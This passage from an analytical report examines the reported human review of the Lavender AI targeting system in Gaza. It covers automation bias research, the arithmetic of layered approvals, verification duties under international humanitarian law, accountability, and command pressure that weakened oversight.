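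For someone reviewing Lavender's names, the rare item is a mistake. If 10 percent of the names are wrong, mistakes are more common than the items people searched for in most of the experiments, which concentrated on rates of 2 to 5 percent. The effect would probably be weaker than in Wolfe's 1 percent condition, but *No stone unturned* found it at 10 percent. People who turned virtual cubes to look for a letter missed it more often when it appeared in 10 percent of trials than in 50 percent, although they didn't give up any sooner.

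*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) offers a closer parallel in its studies of people who label data for AI systems. In one study, 90 percent of the items were targets, close to the share of Lavender's names that the army reported as correct. The labellers wrongly accepted more than half of the items that were not targets.

Combining several people's answers made this worse. Suppose three reviewers each accept a wrong name 55 percent of the time, independently. A majority will then accept it about 57 percent of the time (0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45). If each accepted it only 40 percent of the time, a majority would do so about 35 percent of the time. A majority vote therefore helps only if each reviewer usually recognises a mistake.

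When a list is mostly correct, it is reasonable for a reviewer to lean towards approval. If nine names in ten are right and a file is ambiguous, approval is more likely to be correct. A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should reject a name only if the evidence in the file is at least nine times as likely for a civilian as for a militant. But if he considers bombing a civilian's home ten times as bad as letting a militant go, nine-to-one odds are not enough, and he should reject the name unless the file contains some further evidence that the man is a militant. A reviewer used to seeing correct names may drift towards approving ambiguous ones, even if he would agree that the two mistakes are not equally bad.

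In cancer screening, the rarity of tumours makes people reading scans less willing to report one, while a software warning makes them more willing. With Lavender, both influences would have favoured approval, because the software had flagged each man on the list and the officer had learned to expect it to be right.

### Time pressure and a good track record

Time pressure may make people rely more on software, though the evidence is not entirely consistent. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

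The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, a threshold used in genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI, or about 7 percent, an expert whose own estimate had been correct gave an incorrect one after receiving incorrect advice. There were 19 such cases with the countdown and 19 without it, but with so few cases, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase. The average error in these cases was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, and the experts moved further towards the AI's estimates when they had less time.

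The AI also reduced the experts' average error, so ignoring it would have made them less accurate on average. Rosbach and colleagues caution that pathologists' time pressure normally comes from the number of cases, not a countdown. The same is true of an officer with dozens of names to approve. They describe earlier findings on time pressure as mixed. *Offloading Score* (2026), by contrast, calls the evidence robust enough to use one-hour and four-hour deadlines to test whether a new measure of reliance works.

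A machine's good track record can strongly influence reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system credible. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

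In B.'s account, too, officers stopped checking the machine once it was usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found the same pattern across several experiments, in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

It also matters whether reviewers form a judgment before they see the machine's advice. The cadets gave their own answer before they received any advice, and the pathologists had made their own estimates weeks earlier. Patterson and Kunar report that, in earlier laboratory work, readers of mammograms did best when they examined the image before seeing the software's marks. A Lavender reviewer could not work this way, because he saw a name only after the software had selected it. The cadets' low error rate may therefore understate how often officers would err when reviewing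 a list of nominations, even with time to read the files.

### Bias or obedience

In all these experiments, researchers gave people evidence, asked for their judgment and counted how often they followed bad advice anyway. The Israeli officers described almost the opposite arrangement, in which their superiors reportedly wanted them to treat a nomination much like an order. An officer who did so would have approved wrong names even if he distrusted the software. B., who called himself a stamp of approval, seems to have understood his role.

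The earlier example of 1,000 names suggests that bias may have added few errors. A perfectly alert officer who follows the rule rejects the 20 wrong names with a woman's voice and approves the other 80 wrong names. If he misses 30 percent of the women, the rate at which Wolfe's participants missed rare targets, inattention adds six wrong approvals to the 80 that the rule already allows. Recognising a woman's voice is probably easier than finding a target in a cluttered picture, so six may be an overestimate.

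Bias may still have contributed to the rule. If commanders believed that a 90 percent success rate made individual checks unnecessary, they trusted the tool more than its accuracy warranted, and every officer who followed their instruction repeated the mistake. But if they understood that one name in ten was wrong and accepted this to save time, they made a policy choice, and calling it a cognitive bias would understate how deliberate it was. The officer who said that one accepts the margin of error and lives with it was describing such a choice.

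Kahn and colleagues also attribute what happened to commanders, but they dispute part of the officers' story. In a footnote, they write that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They cite only a December 2024 Washington Post article for this. The two accounts may be compatible. If commanders accepted a 10 percent error rate for junior suspects, operators who spent only seconds on a check could have been carrying out that decision. Kahn and colleagues conclude that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than they should, the cause is a decision by senior leaders, not an operator's automation bias.

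Such instructions have contributed to accidents before. Horowitz and Kahn mention two Patriot air-defence accidents that killed three people in 2003. An automated identification aid made an error, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the accidents more likely.

Telling people to rely on a machine can also be right. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 fighter pilots, whom the US Navy instructs to keep their hands off the control stick during a carrier catapult launch. It does so because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and manual corrections make crashes more likely. The Navy can see the result of each launch within seconds and compare it with what happens when pilots intervene. The Israeli army had one sample, no published comparison with its analysts and, according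 to the officers, no later step that would reveal a wrongly identified man.

### How to tell them apart

Dated orders and approval logs would be the best evidence of why officers approved the names. If review times fell sharply on the day the army gave permission to adopt the lists, the instruction was probably responsible. A gradual decline beforehand would suggest that officers were becoming complacent as they saw more correct names. Logs could also show whether an officer opened a file. An officer who read it, saw that the identity number belonged to a different man and approved the name anyway may have trusted the software over the evidence, while one who never opened it may simply have been following the instruction.

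If all the officers worked under the same instruction, it should have affected them in roughly the same way, whereas the experiments suggest that reliance on a machine's recommendations varies with experience and confidence. Large differences in reliance between officers with similar workloads would therefore be a sign that individual judgment still mattered.

An experiment could measure the effect of the software's score separately from the effect of the reviewers' instructions. Researchers would give reviewers files that include 100 known mistakes. They would tell half of the reviewers to examine each file and the other half to confirm only the person's sex. Within each half, some reviewers would see the score and others would not. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that reviewers who examine the files approve 30 of the mistakes without the score and 45 with it, while those who confirm only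 the sex approve 80 either way. The score would then have led the reviewers who examine the files to approve 15 more mistakes, and the narrower instruction would have let through another 35. Kahn and colleagues similarly suggest that experiments with teams could test the effect of standing procedures.

If the Israeli army had ordered its officers to investigate every name independently, some automation bias would probably have remained, but the officers would have had a chance to overcome it. Patterson and Kunar cite an earlier study in which people told to ignore a computer's marks on mammograms still searched better when the marks were right and worse when the marks were wrong.

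### What training could change

If bias is the problem, training is an obvious remedy, and some evidence supports it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with radiology residents, misleading AI output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents on malignant cases. Advanced residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation were about as accurate with misleading output as with correct output. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that tutors judging teaching decisions were, on average, less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions than participants recruited online. The advanced residents and the tutors knew their subjects better, which may matter more than a warning about automation bias.

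Training has done less to help people catch rare mistakes. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss rare targets, and that the effect has been hard to reduce. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices. Even the very experienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment misread more than half of the mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

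In the Lavender case, a well-trained officer would also have needed permission to use his training. He might have known about automation bias and suspected that a phone had changed hands, but the rule did not require him to check. Kahn argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, and lists organisational policy and doctrine alongside training as ways to reduce the risk. If the officers' account is right, the commanders needed training most, because they decided which checks their staff could skip on the basis of a 90 percent success rate.

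## Later approvals in the strike process and what the law asks of them

A wrong name that passed the 20-second check did not have to lead to a strike, because other people handled it before the air force dropped a bomb. The military defends itself by saying that identifying a target is only one part of a process that ends with an operational commander's decision. As Wolf notes, Israel is among those who argue that anyone judging software like Lavender should consider the whole targeting process. That is fair, since a careless first check does little harm if a careful one follows. But a later check could correct a mistaken identification only if someone rechecked whether the man was a militant and had evidence that could show he was not.

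### From an approved name to a bombed house

After the human check, officers entered the name in Where's Daddy? or a similar program, which alerted them when the man came home. According to Abraham's sources, the army's surveillance systems could easily link people in Gaza to a family house, which made homes convenient to attack. UN figures that Abraham cites are consistent with a policy of attacking men at home. More than half of the people killed in the first month of the war, 6,120, came from 1,340 families. The figures do not show how many of those families lived with a man whom Lavender had listed.

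Staff added names to the tracking programs through "broad hunting", which one source described as copying and pasting from the target lists. The officer who added about 1,200 names on his own initiative said that in retrospect it "seems like a serious decision". If one name in ten was wrong, he put about 120 misidentified men under surveillance. Checking each name for five minutes first would have taken him about 100 hours.

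The alert that a target had come home concerned only his location, and it could introduce a new error. Wolf treats classifying a person as a militant and locating him as separate tasks. An army that picks names from data has to find each man afterwards, whereas a soldier who meets an enemy in uniform already knows where he is. No public account explains how Where's Daddy? located people. If it tracked phones, a cousin carrying a militant's phone could trigger an alert at the cousin's house, leading to a strike on the wrong home even though the nomination was correct. If Lavender had listed a man only because he was using a militant's old phone, tracking that phone would lead to him and seem to confirm that he was a militant.

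Officers then had to choose a bomb. Three sources said that the army attacked junior suspects only with unguided bombs, to save more expensive ones. It therefore did not attack those who lived in high-rise buildings, where it would have needed a precision weapon. Presumably, some civilians and militants on the list survived because of this rule.

The collateral damage limit was the number of expected civilian deaths allowed in a strike on a given class of target. One source said the limit for junior suspects was up to 20 in the first weeks of the war, and another said it was up to 15. B., the senior officer, said it was 15 in the first week, then fell to five and later rose again. He said officers hardly counted the people in a house during that first week. When the limit was five, he said, attacking became "really difficult" because the army couldn't bomb a house if the whole family was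 home.

So the limit could stop attacks, but that depended on the size of the household, not the evidence against the man. Suppose 100 of 1,000 names are wrong, and the limit rules out 40 percent of the strikes on militants and 40 percent of those on civilians. The army calls off 40 mistaken strikes and carries out 60, so the error rate among the 600 men it attacks is still 10 percent.

An officer who counts the civilians in a house also assumes that the target is not one of them. If a listed man lives with ten relatives, the officer weighs one dead militant against ten dead civilians. If the listing is a mistake, the strike would kill eleven civilians and no militants, and no limit on civilian deaths could justify it.

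The count itself was often unreliable. According to Abraham's sources, software took the number of people who lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had supposedly left:

expected occupants = residents before the war × (1 − share of the neighbourhood that left)

A house with ten residents in a half-empty neighbourhood therefore counted as five people. The sources said that the army no longer watched homes to check such estimates, as it had in earlier wars. One called the model "not connected to reality" and recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

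Better evacuation figures would not have fixed this formula. Families tend to leave or stay together, so a household of ten in a half-empty neighbourhood is more likely to have ten people at home, or none, than the five that the formula gives. The army also needed the estimate for houses to which a target had just returned. His return suggests that his family had stayed, so ten is a better guess than five for those houses. Under a limit of five, the formula would allow a strike on such a house even with all ten people at home.

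Hours could pass between the alert and the attack. One officer described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved with his family to another house by the time the air force bombed the first one at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the bombed building. Three sources said they had witnessed a strike on a private home when the intended target was not there. One source said officers sometimes rechecked the location and sometimes assumed that a man who had been home in the last few hours was still there. Checking again just before each attack would have prevented strikes on the wrong place, but it would not have protected a civilian on the list who was at home.

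Pilots could still stop an attack. Eichner (2026), in *Israeli Air Force pilot rejects NAZA claim*, interviewed a reserve colonel who says he has taken part in thousands of strikes. The colonel said planners reject a target if there is uncertainty about it, aircraft may scan for people nearby, and crews can delay an attack, change the bomb or warn the residents first. He was responding to descriptions of the film *NAZA*, which he had not seen. His example of a hard decision was a strike on a Hamas brigade commander, so he may not have had junior suspects in mind. A pilot may see people near a house but cannot see whether the man inside belongs to Hamas. A warning that emptied the building would also let the target escape.

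### Who could approve what

The IDF says its procedures require assessing the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually, "not categorically". It gave Abraham much the same answer in 2024. A fixed limit for every junior suspect, applied without weighing individual cases, would break that rule.

Two other newspapers have since reported on who could approve such strikes. In December 2024 the New York Times published an investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. More than 25 of them had helped select and vet targets, according to Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*. Reuters' *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* reports the newspaper's finding that, immediately after 7 October, the military authorised mid-ranking officers to strike a wide range of military targets when up to 20 civilians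 were at risk. The military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed but said its forces had consistently acted within the law.

On 12 October 2026 Yaniv Kubovich of the Israeli daily Haaretz published the accounts of four more soldiers. The Palestinian Information Center, a partisan Palestinian outlet, retells his report in Arabic in *من “نازا” إلى غرف القصف* (2026) ("From *NAZA* to the bombing rooms"). A drone operator told Kubovich that the team running a strike could go ahead without approval from a senior officer outside the team if it expected to harm no more than 20 uninvolved people. The army graded expected harm at zero, five, 10, 20 or 40 people, and strikes above the permitted level went to higher ranks, up to the chief of staff. According to the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, an intelligence soldier told Haaretz that the criteria for classifying someone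 as a terrorist had also quickly loosened (*İsrailli askerler, Gazze Şeridi'nde sivillerin bulunduğu binaları bombalama talimatı aldıklarını itiraf etti*).

This is closer to independent confirmation than anything available for Lavender itself. Three newsrooms report the figure of 20. A., the officer from a target operation room, told Abraham in 2024 that the army could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two, along with 20 civilians, "even without special permission". The drone operator gave a very similar account two and a half years later, also covering people with only a past connection to Hamas. Both men are anonymous, so outsiders cannot rule out that they are the same person or served together.

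The figure of 20 does not by itself refute the military's account, because a limit can be the point above which an officer needs a superior's permission, while he must still weigh each strike below it. US forces used limits of this kind against Islamic State. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign, said the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he had needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. According to the Israeli soldiers, a strike on a junior suspect expected to kill as many civilians could go ahead without a senior officer's approval.

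The accounts conflict mainly over what officers did below the limit. Abraham's sources said that nobody weighed individual cases, and A. said that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist". The New York Times and Haaretz findings about authority support this only indirectly. *Beschlossen, alle Gebäude über dem Tunnel zu zerstören* (2026), a report on soldiers' testimony by the German broadcaster n-tv, gives slightly stronger support. The soldiers said that the army accepted many civilian deaths even for militarily insignificant targets, which is hard to explain if officers seriously weighed each case.

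Abraham's sources also disagree about how long the attacks on junior suspects lasted, and he does not resolve the contradiction. One source, E., said that the army bombed these men on a massive scale only in the first week or two of the war, then stopped, mainly to save bombs. The other sources indicated that the army had only just begun to adopt Lavender's lists at that point. If E. is right, most names on the long list never led to a strike on a home.

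Sending a decision to a higher rank does not necessarily improve the information behind it. On 31 October 2023 the air force bombed the Jabalia refugee camp to kill Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. Kubovich's sources said that intelligence placed Biari in a tunnel under several large, inhabited buildings but could not establish which one he was under. The army decided to destroy all the buildings above the tunnel, without evacuating them first because he might escape. The sources said the decision went to the chief of staff because planners expected harm to 250 to 300 people. The army replied that it had replanned the attack several times to reduce the harm, that its estimates were not in the hundreds, and that tunnels it did not know about caused more buildings to collapse. If the sources are right, the chief of staff approved the strike while it was still uncertain which building Biari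 was under.

The military also rejects as "completely false" a claim in *NAZA* that it approved a strike with an estimated 500 civilian deaths (Ynet, *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths*, 2026). That dispute concerns exceptional attacks and has little bearing on strikes on junior suspects.

In August 2026 the army began requiring the chief of staff's approval for all strikes in Gaza, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Gaza strikes to require chief of staff's approval amid policy changes*. Yehoshua (2026), in *New Gaza restrictions*, described a strike under this rule on 12 August, of a type that military sources said had once been routine. He linked a temporary halt in targeted killings to political directives during negotiations, so the change was probably not a response to mistaken identifications. The rule was feasible only because strikes had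 become rare. At the pace of the war's first 35 days, about 430 targets a day, one person working ten hours a day would have had about 84 seconds for each.

### How many mistakes several checks can remove

Several approvals in a row can remove most mistakes if the reviewers have different evidence. Suppose three reviewers each catch half of the wrong names that reach them. Of 100 wrong names, on average 50 get past the first, 25 past the second and 12.5 past the third.

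This multiplication works only if a mistake that one reviewer missed is no harder for the next one to catch. Suppose instead that all three read the same record and that half of the mistakes do not show in it. The first reviewer catches the visible half, and the others find nothing more. Three people have now approved the list, and 50 percent of the mistakes are still on it. In general,

share of mistakes left = first miss rate × second miss rate × third miss rate

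where the second and third rates count only mistakes that earlier reviewers let through. The table adds an intermediate case.

| Wrong names left, out of 100 | After one reviewer | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers have independent evidence | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Later reviewers catch one in five of the remaining mistakes | 50 | 40 | 32 |
| All reviewers rely on the same record | 50 | 50 | 50 |

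Steps that deal only with a man's location, the bomb or the number of civilians miss nearly every case of mistaken identity. They may stop a strike on the wrong man, but only for reasons unrelated to his identity.

Under the military's procedure, the intelligence officer who approves an analyst's identification and the commander who decides on the strike could both catch mistakes that the voice check misses. In the earlier example, 1,000 names include 100 mistakes, and the voice check removes 20 of them. If the officer and the commander each caught half of the mistakes that reached them and rejected no militants, 20 wrong names would remain among 920, or 2.2 percent. If they rejected no one, 80 would remain among 980, or 8.2 percent. The military's defence requires an error rate close to the lower figure. Defence sources described hundreds of rejections to Ynet, but mistaken identity was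 not among the reasons they gave, so those rejections do not show that the error rate was that low.

If several steps relied on the same phone record, they could easily all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a militant gives his phone to his brother. Lavender flags the phone's user, an officer hears a man's voice on it, the tracking program follows it to the brother's house, and the software estimates how many people live there. A busy commander could take the agreement between these results for corroboration, although they all depend on the wrong assumption that the militant still has the phone.

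### What the law requires before an attack

The main rules on these decisions are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian. When choosing how to attack, they must take all feasible precautions to minimise harm to civilians. They must not go ahead if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. This last rule is the principle of proportionality. Israel has not joined the protocol, but Wolf thinks the duty to verify is probably part of customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

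Meeting one of these duties does not make up for failing another. A strike expected to kill only the target is still unlawful if the planners made no serious effort to find out who he was. An army that has correctly identified a militant may still break the law by bombing him in a house full of children.

Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage where a mistake could lead to an attack on a civilian, from the choice of method to the location of the target. Otherwise, carelessness in locating a target could undo the care taken in choosing it. During the Kosovo war, for example, an attack hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners mistook it for a different building. On this reading, even if the army knew that a man was home at 8 p.m., it had to check again, if feasible, before bombing the house at 3 a.m. Wolf adds that attacking people at home would appear to maximise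 civilian harm, which raises the separate duty to minimise it.

"Feasible" usually means practicable or practically possible, considering both humanitarian and military needs. Wolf therefore holds that an army must take a precaution when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military drawbacks, which may include delay, staff time and militants who escape. In the invented example used earlier, a list of 37,000 names still has 2,960 mistakes after the voice check. If five more minutes per name halved that number, 50 officers would remove 1,480 wrong names in about six days, or roughly two working hours per wrong name removed. This extra check would be hard to call infeasible unless a few days' delay in attacking junior militants put many soldiers at risk.

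### Whether a statistical test can count as verification

A reasonable legal argument partly supports one officer's view that "statistically it's fine" to trust the machine. Target verification is never certain, and Wolf points out that even a uniform is only an outward sign that someone belongs to an army. Where fighters wear no uniform, several weaker signs may together be strong enough, and an army has to measure its error rate to find out whether they are. Wolf uses the Lavender reports to illustrate this argument without assuming they are accurate.

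The argument supports using a sample to decide whether a tool is fit for use, but it does not show that officers may then ignore evidence about the individual. The duty is to do everything feasible, so officers may not leave a date of birth in the file unread just because the tool performs acceptably on average. Wolf treats a reviewer's additional evidence as a further precaution, which the army must take if feasible.

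The law has not settled how likely it must be that a man is a militant before he can be attacked. Wolf warns that a method with an extremely high error rate may amount to an indiscriminate attack, but gives no figure. Under the protocol, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, but the text does not define how much doubt is enough. A one-in-ten chance of error is too large to ignore in practice, though the chance may be small enough to ignore when the target wears a uniform.

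Abraham's sources said that the army routinely bombed suspects in homes where no military activity was taking place, sometimes hours after locating them. Analysts may still have been short of working time, but nobody in those cases had to decide within seconds. This weakens any defense that compares the officers to soldiers in combat, who often act on worse odds because waiting could get them killed.

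The average error rate can also understate the legal problem. Suppose the army bombs ten houses, each with one listed man and ten relatives, and one of the men is not a militant. If everyone dies, the army has killed nine militants and 101 civilians, instead of the ten and 100 it expected. The overall ratio has barely changed, but the law requires an assessment of each attack, and in one house the army has killed eleven civilians for no military advantage.

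If the military defended the reported practice as statistical verification, it would contradict its own published rules, which do not allow a tool to be the sole basis for a target, however accurate the tool is.

### Who answers for the strike

Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which can include several people. In the process the officers described, a team chose the training data, somebody set the threshold, B. confirmed the person's sex, another officer entered the name in a tracking program, and a pilot dropped the bomb. If the man was a civilian, each of them could say that someone else had identified him or made the final decision. The IDF says that operational commanders, not intelligence analysts, approve strikes, but one of Abraham's intelligence sources claimed to have personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes.

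The more names a person was responsible for, the more certain he could be that some were mistakes. An officer who approves one name from a list that is 90 percent correct has reason to think he is probably right. If he approves ten, and the mistakes are independent, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one is wrong (1 − 0.9¹⁰). For 50 names, the chance is 99.5 percent. Whoever allowed staff to adopt the whole list could be practically certain that it included civilians, even without knowing which names were theirs.

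Criminal liability generally depends on knowledge or intent. An officer who carelessly but honestly took a civilian for a militant may have failed in his duty to verify without committing a war crime. It is harder to say whether a commander is criminally liable if he knew that some people on a list were civilians but not which ones. He could say he wanted to kill only militants and accepted a risk of error, as commanders must in any war. But he had an estimate of how many names were wrong, and he could have ordered checks that would have found some of them. The state's position is simpler, since Israel is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever officer made the mistake.

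A commander cannot repeat every analyst's work, but he may rely on it if he has good reason to believe that the analysts do it properly. If the military's account is right, the analyst who made a mistaken identification and the intelligence officer who approved it should answer for it first. If the officers' account is right, any commander who relied on an examination of each name was relying on a step that staff were allowed to skip, and much of the responsibility belongs to whoever allowed it. Those commanders would also have had few chances to discover the problem, because the officers said that the army had stopped checking whom its strikes on junior suspects killed.

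## Pressure to produce more targets

An army can weaken human oversight of its targeting tools while still requiring an officer's approval. An Israeli intelligence official told The Washington Post in December 2024 that an officer had to sign off on every recommendation from the military's data tools. Other people who had worked with those tools said superiors demanded more targets, accepted less evidence for each one and, for junior suspects, stopped checking whom the strikes had killed.

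### From the cabinet to the target room

On 9 October 2023, two days after the Hamas attack, the Israeli chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told the cabinet that the air force had hit 1,500 targets in Gaza. The prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, asked, "Why not 5,000 targets?" Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved. Netanyahu said he didn't care about targets and told him to bring down buildings. Ben Daniel retells the exchange from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, where the columnist Nahum Barnea attributed it to unnamed sources.

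In an earlier retelling, the Libertarian Institute's *Netanyahu Demanded the IDF Bomb Homes Without Intelligence* (2025), Halevi reports 1,500 targets a day. Ben Daniel's version is more plausible because, at the rate the air force announced for its first hundred hours, it would have struck about 1,700 targets in the first two days.

If Barnea's sources are right, a shortage of approved targets was already limiting the bombing on the third day of the war, and Netanyahu wanted to get around it. The exchange does not show that his demand reached the people who worked with Lavender. He was talking about buildings, and the officers say the army did not adopt Lavender's lists until almost two weeks after the exchange.

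Officers of much lower rank described similar demands. B., the senior officer who used Lavender, told Abraham that his superiors kept saying "Bring us more targets" and that "they really shouted at us". A., from a target operation room, recalled an instruction to bomb whatever they could. Some of the pressure came from colleagues. B. said people around him were frustrated that the army was not attacking enough, even though another thousand Gazans had died by the end of the day, most of them civilians. D., an intelligence officer drafted after the attack, spoke of "hysteria in the professional ranks" and said the only response anyone could think of was to bomb.

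The wish for more targets predated the war. In his 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, complained that however many people an army assigned to the work, "you still cannot produce enough targets per day". He called people a "bottleneck" both in finding targets and in deciding whether to approve them. He also wrote that humans would still decide whether to attack. These positions are hard to reconcile, because an officer who takes time over an approval, or refuses it, creates the bottleneck the book describes.

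### Changes inside Unit 8200

The Washington Post reported that the unit's checks had changed, some of them years before the war. Its investigation drew on documents it obtained and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the military's AI systems.

Unit 8200 had long maintained a "target bank", a list of places and people the military might attack. Analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate a target before it entered the bank. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that "the machine" then generated 100 a day. That would be a 730-fold increase, but Kohavi was boasting about the system and may have been comparing a quiet year with a busy day. When the bombing depleted the bank in 2023, the army refilled it using the Gospel,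 its tool for proposing buildings and other sites as targets. Two people familiar with the operation said this let the campaign continue without interruption.

Three people said that under Sariel the unit cut Arabic specialists, removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. Some of the staff affected would have been well placed to notice the software's mistakes. An internal audit found that some of the unit's language tools misinterpreted important Arabic slang. For example, Hamas operatives often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and one system could not distinguish coded conversations from conversations about fruit.

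Analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the reports sent to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official said. A commander who wanted more evidence for names that came from an algorithm would not have known which names those were.

Two former senior leaders said that the emphasis on technology had eroded a "culture of warning", in which even junior analysts could take a concern directly to the top. They said this was a significant reason the Hamas attack surprised Israel. An experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plans for breaching the border couldn't get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. Former leaders have a motive to blame a successor's reforms for a disaster, and Sariel declined to comment. Still, if a unit makes objections harder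 to raise, its commanders will hear fewer of them, about target lists as well as invasion plans.

Two people told The Post that officers had needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction, and that the army reduced this to one at the outset of the war. A soldier said that in some cases poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target be male. This person accepted the initial reduction "because it's war" but objected that "then they sometimes cut all the work."

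These accounts come from a second newsroom and match the officers' description of Lavender's scores and of the voice check. But most of The Post's sources are also anonymous, and some may have spoken to Abraham too. The accounts also complicate his story, because vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender reportedly took from three minutes to five hours. Kahn and colleagues, who doubted that operators had only seconds to decide, cited a December 2024 article in The Post that is probably this one. It supports their doubt for some teams and contradicts it for others. The standard most likely varied between units and from week to week.

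The Post also reports that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the army's targeting centre. If each worked eight hours a day, together they could have spent an hour on every name on a list of 37,000 in about 15 days. They also had to vet the Gospel's recommendations, so it would have taken longer. Even so, the lack of time that the officer cited for not incriminating every target depended on how soon his superiors wanted the names.

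### What a reviewer gains by approving

Shouting is not the only way to discourage rejections. Suppose an officer has some doubt about a name. If he rejects it, the strike does not happen and a superior who is waiting for targets may ask why. If he approves it and the man was a civilian, nothing happens to the officer unless somebody finds out. An officer who thought only of his own interests would reject the name when

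chance the name is wrong × chance anyone finds out × cost to him if they do > cost to him of rejecting

Suppose being caught in a fatal mistake would be 100 times as bad for him as an awkward conversation about a rejection. The table shows how doubtful he would have to be about the name before rejecting it became the safer choice for him.

| Chance that anyone discovers a wrong approval | Doubt needed before he rejects |
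|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 percent |
| 5 percent | 20 percent |
| 1 percent | 100 percent |

If a mistaken approval had a 50 percent chance of being discovered, a selfish officer given a list that is wrong one time in ten would reject each name unless he found further evidence against the man. At 5 percent, he would approve each name unless he found a reason to doubt it. At 1 percent, he would never do better by rejecting a name, whatever he found. His superiors can therefore get him to approve names without ordering him to, by complaining about delays and not investigating deaths.

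The formula leaves out officers' consciences, but conscience also has more effect when officers learn what their strikes did. One of Abraham's sources said he wanted to be interviewed because of the 3 a.m. strike on a house where his target was gone but two other families remained.

C., who worked with several of the automated programs, said that when an attack on a junior suspect fell through, "you don't care", because another 36,000 names were waiting. By this account, losing one name made almost no difference to the army, so officers could have rejected many. If a team needed 50 approved names a day and rejected one in ten, it would have had to review about 56, which would add two minutes of work at 20 seconds a name.

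Officers didn't have much to gain by reviewing names more carefully, whether names were plentiful or scarce. When names are plentiful, a superior who counts targets will see the time spent on careful review as lost output. At ten minutes each, the same 56 names would take more than nine hours. When names are scarce, every rejection leaves a gap in the day's bombing. B. described days without targets and C. described a list that never ended, so officers may have worked under both conditions at different times.

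### Strikes that nobody followed up

In earlier wars, after a strike on a commander, Israeli intelligence routinely carried out a bomb damage assessment to check whether the target had died and how many civilians had been killed with him. Staff did this partly by listening to the phone calls of bereaved relatives. Sources in the April 2024 +972 Magazine report said that, to save time, the army abolished the assessment for junior militants marked with AI. They did not know how many civilians each of these strikes had killed, or even whether the target was dead.

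An intelligence source had told Local Call much the same that January. He said that unless the target was a senior operative, the air force reported whether the building had blown up, and staff moved on to the next target. The emphasis was on creating "as many targets as possible, as quickly as possible".

The military says the last step in its process is for a separate unit to assess the outcome of each strike. This could be consistent with the sources' accounts, because an assessment might record only that a house collapsed, not who was inside. The military has not published any assessments of strikes on junior suspects, so outsiders can't tell whether those assessments covered who was inside.

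Officers did learn of some mistakes. One said it had happened "many times" that the army bombed a house when the target was not home, so he must have found out somehow. But that was a mistake about the target's location. To discover that a dead man had never been a militant, someone would have had to find out what he did for a living or why his phone had attracted suspicion. His relatives might well have mentioned both when they talked about him after his death.

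When the army dropped the assessments, it also lost its best chance to update the 90 percent accuracy figure. The follow-up calls could have provided a second estimate, based on the men the army had bombed, as the targeting threshold changed and phones passed to other people. Without that estimate, commanders had no regular count of mistakes, although they could count destroyed houses every day.

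### How demand can shorten the check

The officers described most of a feedback loop. When strikes used up the names above the threshold, superiors demanded more, so staff lowered the threshold and the list grew. If the same staff then had to clear a longer list, they would give each name less attention and approve more of them, and the air force would use up the names faster.

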